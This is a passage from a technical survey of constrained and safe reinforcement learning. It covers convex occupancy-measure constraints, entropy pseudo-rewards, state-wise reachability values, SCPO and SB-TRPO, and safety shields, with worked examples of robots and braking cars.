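Grontas and colleagues give two further uses. If a robot's model of its environment is reliable only near the behaviour that produced the data, constraining the robot to a ball around that behaviour keeps it where the model is reliable. If the designer knows only that the true cost function lies in a set $\mathcal{A}$, the constraint $\sup_{c' \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,(c'(s,a) - c(s,a)) \le \epsilon$ limits how much the policy's cost under any $c'$ in $\mathcal{A}$ can exceed its cost under $c$.

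### Two rooms

Suppose the robot works in a building with two adjoining rooms, and each run lasts 100 steps. Ignore discounting, and let $p$ be the average share of time that it spends in the left room. The entropy over rooms is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Always staying left and always staying right both have an entropy of 0, and an even mix has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the entropy must be at least 0.611, $p$ can range from about 0.3 to 0.7.

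No single linear limit can permit the even mix and also exclude staying in either room forever. The mix has the average cost of the two rooms, so any limit that permits it also permits staying forever in the room with the lower cost. Two linear limits are enough here, one for $p \ge 0.3$ and one for $p \le 0.7$, because the permitted set is an interval.

With three rooms, the possible shares of time spent in each fill a triangle, and the highest entropy is $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$. Requiring an entropy of at least 1 leaves a rounded region around the centre, with no straight edges. Any finite number of linear limits leaves a region with straight edges, so an exact description needs infinitely many, one tangent at every point of the boundary. In a plane, a few tangents give a good approximation. Twelve tangents to a circle, for example, overshoot its radius by at most 3.5%. But the number needed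 for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of states.

### A reward that depends on the policy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward for the next step and the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big].$$

This only works if each step has a reward that does not depend on the policy. Entropy has no such reward, because whether another step in the left room improves coverage depends on where the robot spends all its other steps, including those in other runs.

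Algorithms for convex CMDPs get around this with calculus. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let $F$ be any smooth function of the occupancy measure. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta F(\rho_\theta) = \nabla_\theta \sum_{s,a} \rho_\theta(s,a)\,\tilde r(s,a), \qquad \tilde r(s,a) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \rho(s,a)},$$

where $\tilde r$ stays fixed at its value for the current policy. The right-hand side is the ordinary policy gradient for the reward $\tilde r$, known as a pseudo-reward. The algorithm recomputes it whenever the policy changes.

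| Function of the occupancy measure | Pseudo-reward for the pair $(s,a)$ |
|---|---|
| Expected cost, $\sum\rho c$ | $c(s,a)$ |
| Entropy | $-\ln\rho(s,a) - 1$ |
| KL divergence from the expert | $\ln\rho(s,a) - \ln\rho_E(s,a) + 1$ |
| Half the squared Euclidean distance from the expert | $\rho(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)$ |

If the robot spends 80% of its time in the left room, the entropy pseudo-rewards are 0.223 for the left room and 1.609 for the right, leaving out the constant $-1$. The next update therefore sends it to the right room more often. When the robot splits its time evenly, the pseudo-rewards are equal and the updates stop.

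For a constraint, the pseudo-reward gives the tangent to the curved boundary at the point relevant to the current policy, so the algorithm never has to list all the other tangents. A robot that fully maximised the rewards 0.223 and 1.609 would move to the right room and stay there until the next update, when it would move back. To avoid this switching, a method must either take small steps or average over many policies.

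It also has to estimate $\rho$ from a limited number of runs. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) points out that this is hard partly because the balance equation for a state sums over the state-action pairs that lead into it, whereas an agent observes what comes next. The paper instead trains a neural network to assign high probability to the visited states.

### From a mixture of policies to a single one

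*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) treats the problem as a game between two players. The designer chooses a vector of measurements $z$, such as the distance travelled, collisions and visits to each square, and a convex set that should contain its expected total $\bar z(\pi)$ under the policy $\pi$. In each round, the first player picks a direction $w$ in which the measurements stray from the set. The second player uses any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy that does well under the reward $-w \cdot z$. The first player then adjusts $w$ by a gradient step. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns a mixed policy, which draws one of the $T$ policies at random before each run and follows it to the end.

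If the target set is a convex cone, the distance of this mixture from the set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most

$$\Big(\frac{B}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon_1\Big)\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + \epsilon_0 + 2\epsilon_1,$$

where $B$ bounds the size of a measurement, $\epsilon_0$ is the error of the reinforcement learning algorithm and $\epsilon_1$ the error in estimating $\bar z$. More rounds shrink the first term but not the others. For other bounded convex sets, Miryoosefi and colleagues add one coordinate to the measurements and prove a similar bound.

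They tested the algorithm on a small grid where a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, and where one action in twenty is replaced by a random one. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2 and the reward at least $-0.17$. A third constraint kept the distribution of visits within a Euclidean distance of 0.12 of a uniform distribution over the upper-right half of the grid. Over 25 runs, the algorithm met the safety limit after about 8,000 steps and reached a reward similar to that of RCPO, a Lagrangian method that cannot handle the third constraint. RCPO was maximising reward, whereas the new algorithm only had to reach a threshold set slightly below RCPO's final reward. The test therefore shows that the rover can meet all three constraints, but not which method obtains more reward.

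Ying and colleagues avoid the game and gradually update a single policy. They use the Lagrangian method for CMDPs, with $g(\rho_\theta)$ in place of the excess cost and pseudo-rewards in the gradient step. Like Ding and colleagues, they cap the multiplier at a value that depends on the margin in Slater's condition. They prove that the shortfall in the objective and the constraint violation, both averaged over $T$ iterations, shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so cutting the bound tenfold takes a thousand times as many iterations. If $f$ is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the rate improves to $T^{-1/2}$, and the same cut takes a hundred times as many. These rates are for iterations with exact gradients and don't include the runs needed to estimate the gradients.

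A variant of the method replaces $g(\rho) \le 0$ with the stricter $g(\rho) + \delta \le 0$, where $\delta$ also shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. For large enough $T$, the bound on the violation is then exactly zero, and the objective converges at the same rate as before. But the bound is on the sum of $g$ over all iterations, in which cautious policies offset dangerous ones, so the delivery robot's ten-round cycle would also have zero violation.

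Wolf and colleagues object to such guarantees for this reason, and add that averaging the parameters of neural networks generally makes no sense. One could store every network and draw one before each run, as Miryoosefi and colleagues do. Because $g$ is convex, the mixture would satisfy the constraint whenever the average of $g$ does, but some runs would still follow a policy that breaks the limit on its own. *Double Duality* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to unknown environments with very large state spaces, but it also measures violation on a mixed policy. The algorithm of Grontas and colleagues converges to a single policy. It alternates between solving a slightly modified decision problem and moving to the nearest point of the constraint set. It can detect that no policy satisfies the constraint, but it needs to know the environment's transition probabilities.

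Wolf and colleagues aim for a single policy without such knowledge. They drop the multiplier and minimise

$$-H(\rho_\theta) + \beta\,\big(\max\{0,\,g(\rho_\theta)\}\big)^2$$

with a fixed weight $\beta$. In each iteration the algorithm collects a batch of runs, estimates $\rho$ from the batch, computes pseudo-rewards for the entropy and the penalty, and takes one gradient step using the same batch.

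Suppose the right-hand room is hazardous and the robot may spend at most 20% of its time there. The highest entropy within this limit is 0.500, reached at exactly 20%. Under the penalty method, the robot spends 25.4% of its time in the room with $\beta = 10$ and 20.7% with $\beta = 100$. The penalty's slope is zero at the limit, so a little more time in the room always raises the entropy by more than it raises the penalty. A larger $\beta$ reduces the excess but does not eliminate it.

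The guarantee takes the same form. The last policy's entropy is within $\epsilon$ of the highest the constraints allow, and its expected violation is at most $\epsilon$. The proof sets $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\epsilon$ and needs about $\epsilon^{-6}$ runs, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of runs by 64. The proof assumes zero duality gap, which is weaker than Slater's condition. When the limits are linear, this assumption holds if at least one policy satisfies them, even with no slack. The proof also requires that small changes in the occupancy measure correspond to small changes in the parameters. Wolf and colleagues verify this for a table of action probabilities in a finite environment where any state can be the starting state, but not for neural networks.

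### Tests of the penalty method

Wolf and colleagues compared their method with their own implementation of Ying and colleagues' primal-dual method, which they tuned by trying seven values for each of three settings. The first task used a grid with four holes in the middle. Each step in a hole had a cost of 50, any other step had a cost of $-0.001$, and the average cost had to be at most zero, so the agent could spend at most about one step in 50,000 in a hole. The second task was to swing up a hanging pole by moving a cart, while keeping the cart within 2 units of the centre. The objective in both tasks was to maximise entropy.

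The table shows how often the policies late in training met each criterion. It covers the last 1,000 training rounds for each of 10 random seeds on the grid, and the last 500 rounds for each of 5 seeds on the cart task.

| Criterion | Penalty method | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: constraint exceeded by at most 0.1 | 97.21% | 65.33% |
| Grid: constraint exceeded by at most 0.01 | 92.43% | 51.01% |
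| Cart: constraint exceeded by at most 0.1 | 96.89% | 70.03% |
| Cart: constraint exceeded by at most 0.01 | 94.49% | 53.33% |
| Cart: swing-up for more than 60 steps | 86.11% | 41.64% |

These figures matter to anyone who has to stop training and deploy the latest policy, because the primal-dual method kept oscillating around the limit and its result depended on when training stopped. But the tolerances are looser than they look. On the grid, an excess of 0.1 means spending 0.2% of the time in holes, about a hundred times the permitted share, and an excess of 0.01 means about eleven times the permitted share.

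The penalty method was not very sensitive to the weight $\beta$ once it was large enough. Raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 100 on the grid left the final entropy almost unchanged but delayed convergence from about 2,200 rounds to 10,000. The $\beta$ needed does depend on the units of cost, and when Wolf and colleagues reduced the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed a larger $\beta$ for similar results. They saw no need for the very large batches in the theorem and used only 8 runs per batch in their comparison on the grid.

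Both comparisons use linear constraints, which an ordinary CMDP can already express, although the entropy objective is not linear. The evidence for curved constraints is thinner. In one test, a reference policy always steered a point towards the centre of a square, and the KL divergence from it could be at most 2, 20 or 200. With larger limits, the learned policy covered the square more evenly. A Euclidean limit on the grid had a similar effect. Wolf and colleagues do not compare the method with any other on either test. The cart and the point also move in continuous spaces, which the theorem does not cover. In these spaces, the method has to approximate the distribution of states with a mixture of 16 bell curves.

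### An average over runs, and a single run

The occupancy measure averages over runs, so constraints on it apply only to that average. Suppose the robot in the two-room building tosses a coin at the start of each run and stays in the chosen room for all 100 steps. On average it spends half its time in each room, so its entropy is 0.693, the maximum, but each run covers only one room. A robot that changes rooms at every step has the same average shares and covers both rooms in every run. The game of Miryoosefi and colleagues could easily produce the coin-tossing behaviour, since it collects policies that each favour one direction and draws one per run.

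Mutti and colleagues raise this objection in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022), arguing that an agent has only a finite number of runs, $n$, so the objective should concern the states it visits in those runs. Let $d_n$ be the observed share of time spent in each state over the $n$ runs. The finite-trial objective is $\mathbb{E}[f(d_n)]$ instead of $f(\mathbb{E}[d_n])$. The two are equal when $f$ is linear, so the distinction doesn't matter in ordinary reinforcement learning. When $f$ is concave, the finite-trial value is never higher. For the coin-tossing robot, the expected entropy is 0 over one run, 0.347 over two and 0.640 over ten. For the robot that alternates, it is 0.693 in all three cases.

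The same problem affects imitation. If an expert inspects both rooms in every run, the coin-tossing robot matches the expert's average room shares exactly, though none of its runs looks like one of the expert's. But judging each run separately can also go wrong. If the expert tosses a coin, every run of a perfect copy has a KL divergence of 0.693 from the expert's average, so a per-run limit of 0.5 would forbid the robot from behaving like the expert.

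The right version therefore depends on how many runs count together. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that the two formulations coincide as the number of runs goes to infinity. In the two-room example, ten runs are enough to close most of the gap. The average is suitable for a robot that maps the same building every night, but not for one that gets a single chance to search a collapsed building.

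Wolf and colleagues measure entropy over state-action pairs, which helps in the two-room case. A robot that decides at random at each step whether to change rooms uses four pairs evenly and has an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$, twice that of the coin-tosser. But this measure does not guarantee that each run covers both rooms. If the way back from one room is long or blocked, a high average may still come from runs that each cover only one side.

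A direct remedy is to add the number of visits to each room to the state and give the entropy of the run as a reward at the end, which turns the problem back into ordinary reinforcement learning. With 100 steps, there are only 101 possible final counts for two rooms, but up to about $10^{46}$ for a grid of 64 squares. Wolf and colleagues list the finite-trial studies among work on problems without constraints. Their own guarantee, like those of Miryoosefi and of Ying, does not limit what can happen in a single run.

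## Constraints that must hold at every step

A state-wise constraint applies to every step of every run. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give collision avoidance as an example, because it depends only on the present state of the car. Their problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s_t,a_t) \le w \;\text{ at every step of every trajectory that } \pi \text{ can produce.}$$

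To keep the agent out of an unsafe set, one can define a safety margin $h(s)$ that is non-negative in permitted states and negative in unsafe ones, and require $h(s_t) \ge 0$ for every $t$.

### A car that has not crashed yet

A car drives straight at a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s². To stop, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ m}.$$

At 20 m/s and 24 m from the wall, the car can no longer avoid a crash. Even with full braking at 8 m/s², it reaches the wall at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 24} = 4$ m/s. Yet it has not touched anything, and if $h$ is the distance to the wall, its margin is still 24 m. An agent that only checks whether its next state is a violation will therefore drive on until no action can prevent a crash.

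With $x$ for the distance and $v$ for the speed, the unsafe set is $x < 0$. The feasible set, from which some policy can stay out of the unsafe set for ever, is

$$x \ge \frac{v^2}{16}.$$

The car needs 6.25 m to stop from 10 m/s and 56.25 m from 30 m/s. States with $0 \le x < v^2/16$ are not violations, but every policy leads from them to a violation. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) also defines a feasible set for each policy. A driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, while the car can stop in 25 m, so the driver's feasible set is smaller than the car's.

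From any state in the feasible set, at least one action leads to another state in the set. An agent can therefore stay safe forever by checking at each step that its next state is in the feasible set. Checking only that the next state is outside the unsafe set is not enough. Finding the feasible set is difficult when nobody has supplied the braking formula.

### The worst margin instead of the sum

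The usual value function adds up future rewards or costs. For a state-wise constraint, the useful quantity is the worst margin on the trajectory, under the policy that makes it as large as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} h(s_t).$$

The feasible set is then the set of states with $V(s) \ge 0$. If the wall is treated as a line on the road, so that an overrun counts as a negative distance, the car's value is $x - v^2/16$, which is 5 at 30 m and $-1$ at 24 m. A good margin at one moment cannot compensate for a bad one at another. The value also differs between a car that stops 5 m short and one that stops 5 cm short, while a cost that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise is 0 for both.

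Control engineers call this approach Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis and traditionally do the computation on a grid. With 100 values per variable, the car needs 10,000 grid points, but a drone described by six variables needs a trillion, so researchers have turned to reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learning a good estimate takes many samples, which is a problem for an agent that can make only a few attempts.

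Learning relies on a recursion, which *CrossSafe* (2026) gives for deterministic environments:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under action $a$. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one still to come.

The true value satisfies this equation, but so do others. Take a car parked 5 m from the wall, which can simply stay there. Its equation is $V = \min\{5, V\}$, and both $V = 5$ and $V = -3$ satisfy it, so an estimate that starts too low may never recover. In technical terms, the update is not a contraction, meaning that it does not reliably shrink errors. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason why Fisac and colleagues introduced a discount factor in 2019. Their update is

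$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

For the parked car, the only solution is now $V = 5$. Every update shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. The present margin counts if the episode ends, and the worse of the present margin and the future value counts if it continues.

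### The backup by hand

A robot is on a dry tile at the top of a corridor that slopes down to a stairwell. It can stay there or roll on. The next four tiles are icy, and on them the robot slides one tile towards the stairs at every step, whatever it does. The margin $h$ is the number of tiles to the stairs, and $-1$ on the stairs, where the robot then remains. If the initial estimate is $V = h$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and all the tiles are updated together, the first update for the last icy tile gives $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \min\{1, -1\} = -0.8$.

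| | Dry tile | Ice, 4 from stairs | Ice, 3 | Ice, 2 | Ice, 1 | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start ($V = h$) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Update 1 | 5 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Update 2 | 5 | 2.29 | 1.29 | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Update 3 | 5 | 1.561 | −0.168 | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Update 4 and later | 5 | 0.249 | −0.168 | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |
| True value | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

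The danger spreads back from the stairs by one tile per update. The dry tile keeps its value of 5 because the robot can stay there. But the calculation settles on a positive value for the first icy tile, which is wrong because a robot on that tile is certain to fall.

The discounted value is never below the true value. The term $(1-\gamma)h(s)$ mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the worst margin from that state onward. A state with a negative discounted value is therefore infeasible, but one with a positive discounted value may be infeasible too.

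The error can be large at commonly used discount factors. If the car makes ten decisions per second, its discounted value at 24 m is about 1.09 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the doomed car counts as safe. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the value is about $-0.78$, which has the right sign. Both *λ-Reachability* and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) note that the discounted value approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1. However, learning also slows down. The initial error is guaranteed to shrink to 1% of its size after 459 updates at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only after 4,603 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

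Two papers from 2026 try to keep the discount without moving the boundary. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some earlier discounted formulations changed the meaning of the reachability problem. It proposes an update that keeps the zero boundary in the correct place, and its numerical results agree closely with Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

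*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different quantity. The agent earns $\beta^k$ if it first reaches a known safe base set at step $k$ without a violation, and 0 if it never does. Discounting reduces the value of a late arrival but never to zero, so it doesn't change which states have a positive value. If the base set is "stationary in front of the wall" and $\beta = 0.99$, the car at 30 m can stop in 25 steps and has a value of about 0.78, while the car at 24 m has a value of 0. But a recovery that takes 500 steps has a value of only 0.007, which a neural network could easily estimate as zero. In a random environment, a positive value also only means that the agent has some chance of arriving safely.

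Approximation error causes a similar problem under any of these updates. If a network can overestimate the car's value by 1 m, it may classify the car as safe at 24 m. Requiring an estimated value of at least 1 m would prevent this, but the car would brake earlier than necessary. The designer would also have to know that the error is at most 1 m, and training a network does not normally provide such a bound.

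### A multiplier for every state

Fisac and colleagues' backup finds the safest policy, which for a car may be to stay parked. So that the policy can also collect reward, Yu and colleagues replace the maximum over actions with the current policy's action. This gives the worst margin under that policy, $V_h^\pi(s)$, which must be non-negative at every starting state from which safety is possible. The policy then needs to take the safest action only near the boundary of the feasible set and can pursue reward elsewhere.

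A single Lagrange multiplier cannot enforce this, because it would act on an average over starting states, and a car with 30 m to spare would compensate for one that overruns by 1 m. Yu and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to output a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. In the sign convention used here, their method seeks

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[ V_r^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\, V_h^\pi(s) \big],$$

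where $V_r^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ and $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. At a state where the worst margin is negative, $\lambda(s)$ rises. If the state is feasible, the policy can respond by becoming safer, and $\lambda(s)$ settles. If the state is doomed, $\lambda(s)$ rises until it hits a cap. The reward then hardly matters, and the policy learns to make the violation as small as it can. The agent therefore never needs to know the feasible set in advance.

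The multipliers also roughly indicate the feasible set. According to *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which uses state-wise multipliers with a different safety critic, a multiplier is zero for a state inside the feasible set, positive and finite for one on the boundary, and infinite for one outside. At 20 m/s, the car's multiplier should be zero at 60 m, positive at 25 m and at the cap at 24 m. In practice, a finite threshold has to replace infinity, so a feasible state with a very large multiplier could be mistaken for an infeasible one.

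Yu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if the environment is finite and deterministic, some policy satisfies all the constraints, and the three learning rates differ enough, with the values adapting fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. If training runs start from every feasible state, a policy that satisfies the constraints also has the largest possible feasible set. If all runs start 60 m from the wall, the constraint does not cover a car that an unexpected event puts 26 m away at full speed. The algorithm also learns $V_h^\pi$ with the discounted update, so its estimates have the same optimistic error as those in the icy corridor.

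The first experiment resembles the braking car. An object moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5 in either direction, and both its position and its speed must stay between $-5$ and 5. Its stopping distance is $v^2$, so at position 4 it may approach the limit at a speed of at most 1. The learned feasible set closely matched a numerical solution. A planning method found a smaller set using a barrier function, a hand-designed formula for how fast the system may approach the boundary.

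In the second experiment, a simulated drone had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5, although parts of the circle lay outside that band. Over five runs, the reachability method learned to follow the circle where the limits allowed, without violations. The barrier-function version also avoided violations, but its drone only flew horizontally. An ordinary Lagrangian method and a fixed-penalty method earned higher returns by leaving the band.

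Yu and colleagues then tested their method in Safety Gym, where agents had to avoid hazards or pillars using only sensor readings. It had the lowest violation rate, with returns comparable to or better than those of the barrier-type methods. These tests measure safety after convergence. Early in training, the method violated the constraint more often because it explores the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it.

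### Tracking the highest cost so far

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the maximum back into a sum. Their algorithm, SCPO, adds to the state the highest cost so far, $M_t$, and charges the agent only when it sets a new record:

$$D_t = \max\{c_t - M_t,\, 0\}, \qquad \sum_{t} D_t = \max_t c_t.$$

If the costs in a run are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the charges are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. When the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, $M_t$ works as a failure flag.

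SCPO limits the expected value of the highest cost at any step in a run. Zhao and colleagues first limit the expected cost of each step, then replace that constraint with the stricter limit on the expected maximum. If every ten-step run contains one violation of cost 1 at a random step, the expected cost of each step is only 0.1, but the expected maximum is 1.

Because the maximum is now a sum, SCPO can bound how much it rises from one policy to the next. Let $\pi_k$ be the current policy, $\pi$ a candidate for the next one and $M$ the highest cost in a run. Then

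$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[M] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[M] + \hat\Delta + 2(H+1)\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\delta/2},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the current policy's runs predict, $\delta$ limits the KL divergence between the two policies, $H+1$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change that the candidate's choice of action makes in any state. SCPO picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward for which the right-hand side stays within the limit. If it can solve this problem exactly, every new policy satisfies the constraint in expectation, even during training.

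In practice, SCPO estimates these terms from samples and simplifies the problem. When it finds no admissible candidate, it takes a step that only reduces the cost. This case matters because Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero in their experiments. The right-hand side can be zero only if the candidate already has no violations, so the guarantee offers little help before SCPO reaches such a policy.

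The tests of SCPO used an extended Safety Gym in which robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards or pillars. The robots included a point, a swimmer, a drone, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. After convergence, SCPO had an average cost per episode near zero on the point, swimmer, drone, ant and walker tasks. None of the other methods did, although they had the same limit of zero. During training on a task with a point robot and eight hazards, however, SCPO's expected maximum cost stayed above zero, ranging from about 0.01 to 0.05.

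With this method, the humanoid had a lower cost per step than with any other, but a higher cost per episode than with several of them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher cost per episode to the longer routes the humanoid took around hazards, which gave it more steps in which to incur costs.

The extra variable also made learning harder. Once a run has passed its highest cost, all later cost increments are zero, so most of the training data for the cost estimate is zeros. Zhao and colleagues discarded enough of them to balance the data. Without this step, the drone earned less reward and its cost did not converge to near zero.

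### From the expectation to a high probability

A limit on the expected maximum still permits rare, serious violations. Suppose the limit is 0.2. One policy has a maximum cost of 0.1 in every run, and another has a maximum of 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest. Both have an expected maximum of 0.1, so SCPO accepts both. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, add the variance to the constraint:

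$$\mathbb{E}[M] + k\,\mathrm{Var}[M] \le w.$$

With $k = 2$, the steady policy still scores 0.1. The erratic policy has a variance of 0.09 and scores 0.28, so the new constraint excludes it. The algorithm, ASCPO, uses runs of the current policy to estimate upper bounds on the next policy's mean and variance.

Zhao and colleagues prove that $M$ stays within the limit with a probability of at least

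$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2\psi + 1},$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest variance that any policy produces. The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and this makes it demanding. With a variance of 0.01, $k = 10$ guarantees a probability of only 50%. A guarantee of 99% takes $k \approx 99.5$, which keeps the mean about ten standard deviations below the limit. The designer also has to know $\psi$ to convert a desired probability into a value of $k$, and the smaller $\psi$ is, the larger $k$ has to be.

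ASCPO and the reachability methods track the same quantity, since the running maximum at the end of a run equals the worst cost that a reachability value would give at its start. Zhao and colleagues prefer the sum because it lets them bound the difference between two policies. In 2024 they knew of no reachability-based method in safe reinforcement learning with such a bound. They report that ASCPO handled state-wise constraints better than existing methods on simulated robots. The guarantee applies to the exact bounds on mean and variance, but the algorithm has to use estimates from samples.

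Neither SCPO nor ASCPO learns the feasible set explicitly. If a run starts with the car at 24 m, no policy can keep the maximum cost within a limit that forbids crashes, and the algorithm has no separate value showing that the starting state is the cause. Both algorithms also learn from violations. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) adds a filter to SCPO that replaces unsafe actions during training but still penalizes the policy for the violations the filter prevented.

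### Aiming for zero cost without giving up the task

Another approach keeps the ordinary cumulative cost, sets its limit to zero and changes how the policy reaches that limit. Constrained Policy Optimization, the method from the Safety Gym tests that tries to keep every policy within the limit, does badly when the limit is zero. If no nearby policy has zero cost, the method ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can.

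This can fail if the office is in a room that also contains a stairwell. An untrained robot moves about the room at random and sometimes falls down the stairs. The fastest way to reduce the cost may be to stop entering the room, but then the robot never learns to enter and turn away from the stairs. Wagner and colleagues construct a similar example with two decisions, in which Constrained Policy Optimization can never raise the probability of the first action, which is harmless and leads to the reward.

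Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires only a fraction $\beta$ of the possible reduction in cost at each update:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big), \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta.$$

Here $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost of any policy whose KL divergence, averaged over states, is within the permitted limit. If the current cost is 0.4 and $c_k^*$ is 0.2, then $\beta = 0.75$ requires a cost of at most 0.25. Within that limit, the update can improve the reward. With $\beta = 1$, the rule is the same as in Constrained Policy Optimization.

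Wagner and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, if zero-cost policies exist and $\beta$ is below 1, the cost converges to zero and the reward converges to the highest value that any zero-cost policy achieves. The proof assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly. The practical version blends two gradient steps, one that favours reward and one that favours safety, and guarantees only local improvements.

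They tested it on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with a limit of zero and $\beta = 0.75$. Each method trained for 20 million steps from each of five random starting points. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation, over the last 50 episodes of training, and the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The Lagrangian method adds a multiplier to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm.

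| Task | SB-TRPO: safe episodes | Return | Constrained Policy Optimization: safe episodes | Return | Lagrangian: safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 | 81% | 11 |
| Point, push | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 | 78% | −0.49 |
| Car, push | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 | 89% | −0.19 |
| Point, goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 | 79% | 0.09 |
| Car, goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 | 75% | 0.23 |
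| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 | 60% | 72 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 | 33% | 1.3 |

SB-TRPO combines safety with task progress better than the other two in most rows, but it still enters unsafe states on the harder tasks. The car that drives to goals violates the constraint in about a third of its episodes, even though the algorithm is designed for zero violations. Constrained Policy Optimization is safer there, but its return is negative. None of the eleven methods in the full comparison exceeded 93% safe episodes on any push or goal task.

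Loosening the limit to 15 did not help the other methods much either. Wagner and colleagues found that these methods became clearly less safe on the circle and speed tasks without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but became less safe.

Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to rare costs, which seldom give the agent a signal, and to noisy gradients from a limited number of runs. All the methods share both problems. They train in simulation, where violations do no harm, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

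## Filters that correct unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. At each step the policy proposes an action $a$, the filter predicts its effect, and the robot executes $\phi(s,a)$, which is either $a$ itself or a replacement. If the filter works, the robot is safe even when the policy is untrained. But a Lagrangian method can learn about a hazard from unsafe actions the robot has already taken, whereas a filter needs an accurate prediction of an action's effect before the robot takes it.

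The filter has to keep the robot in the feasible set, not just out of the unsafe set at the next step. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call an action safe if every state it can lead to is in the feasible set. They call a filter perfect if it meets two conditions:

$$\phi(s,a) \text{ is safe for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ whenever } a \text{ is safe.}$$

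### Shields for finite models

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) proposed computing the forbidden actions from a finite model of the environment. When safety means avoiding a set of unsafe states, the computation starts with all other states. It repeatedly removes any state where every available action could lead outside the remaining states, until there are no more to remove. The shield then forbids any action that could lead outside the states that are left.

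In the icy corridor that slopes down to the stairs, the first round deletes the tile next to the stairs, and the next three rounds delete the other icy tiles. The dry tile stays because the robot can stand still there. The shield therefore forbids rolling from the dry tile onto the ice.

The shield takes unlikely events into account, so it bans a crossing even if the robot would slip only once in a million attempts. Its guarantee also covers only the finite model. Oh and colleagues contrast this with filters that work directly on the original, often continuous, states. If the model treats a half-metre tile as dry but one corner is icy, the shield may let the robot move onto the ice.

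### Changing an action as little as possible

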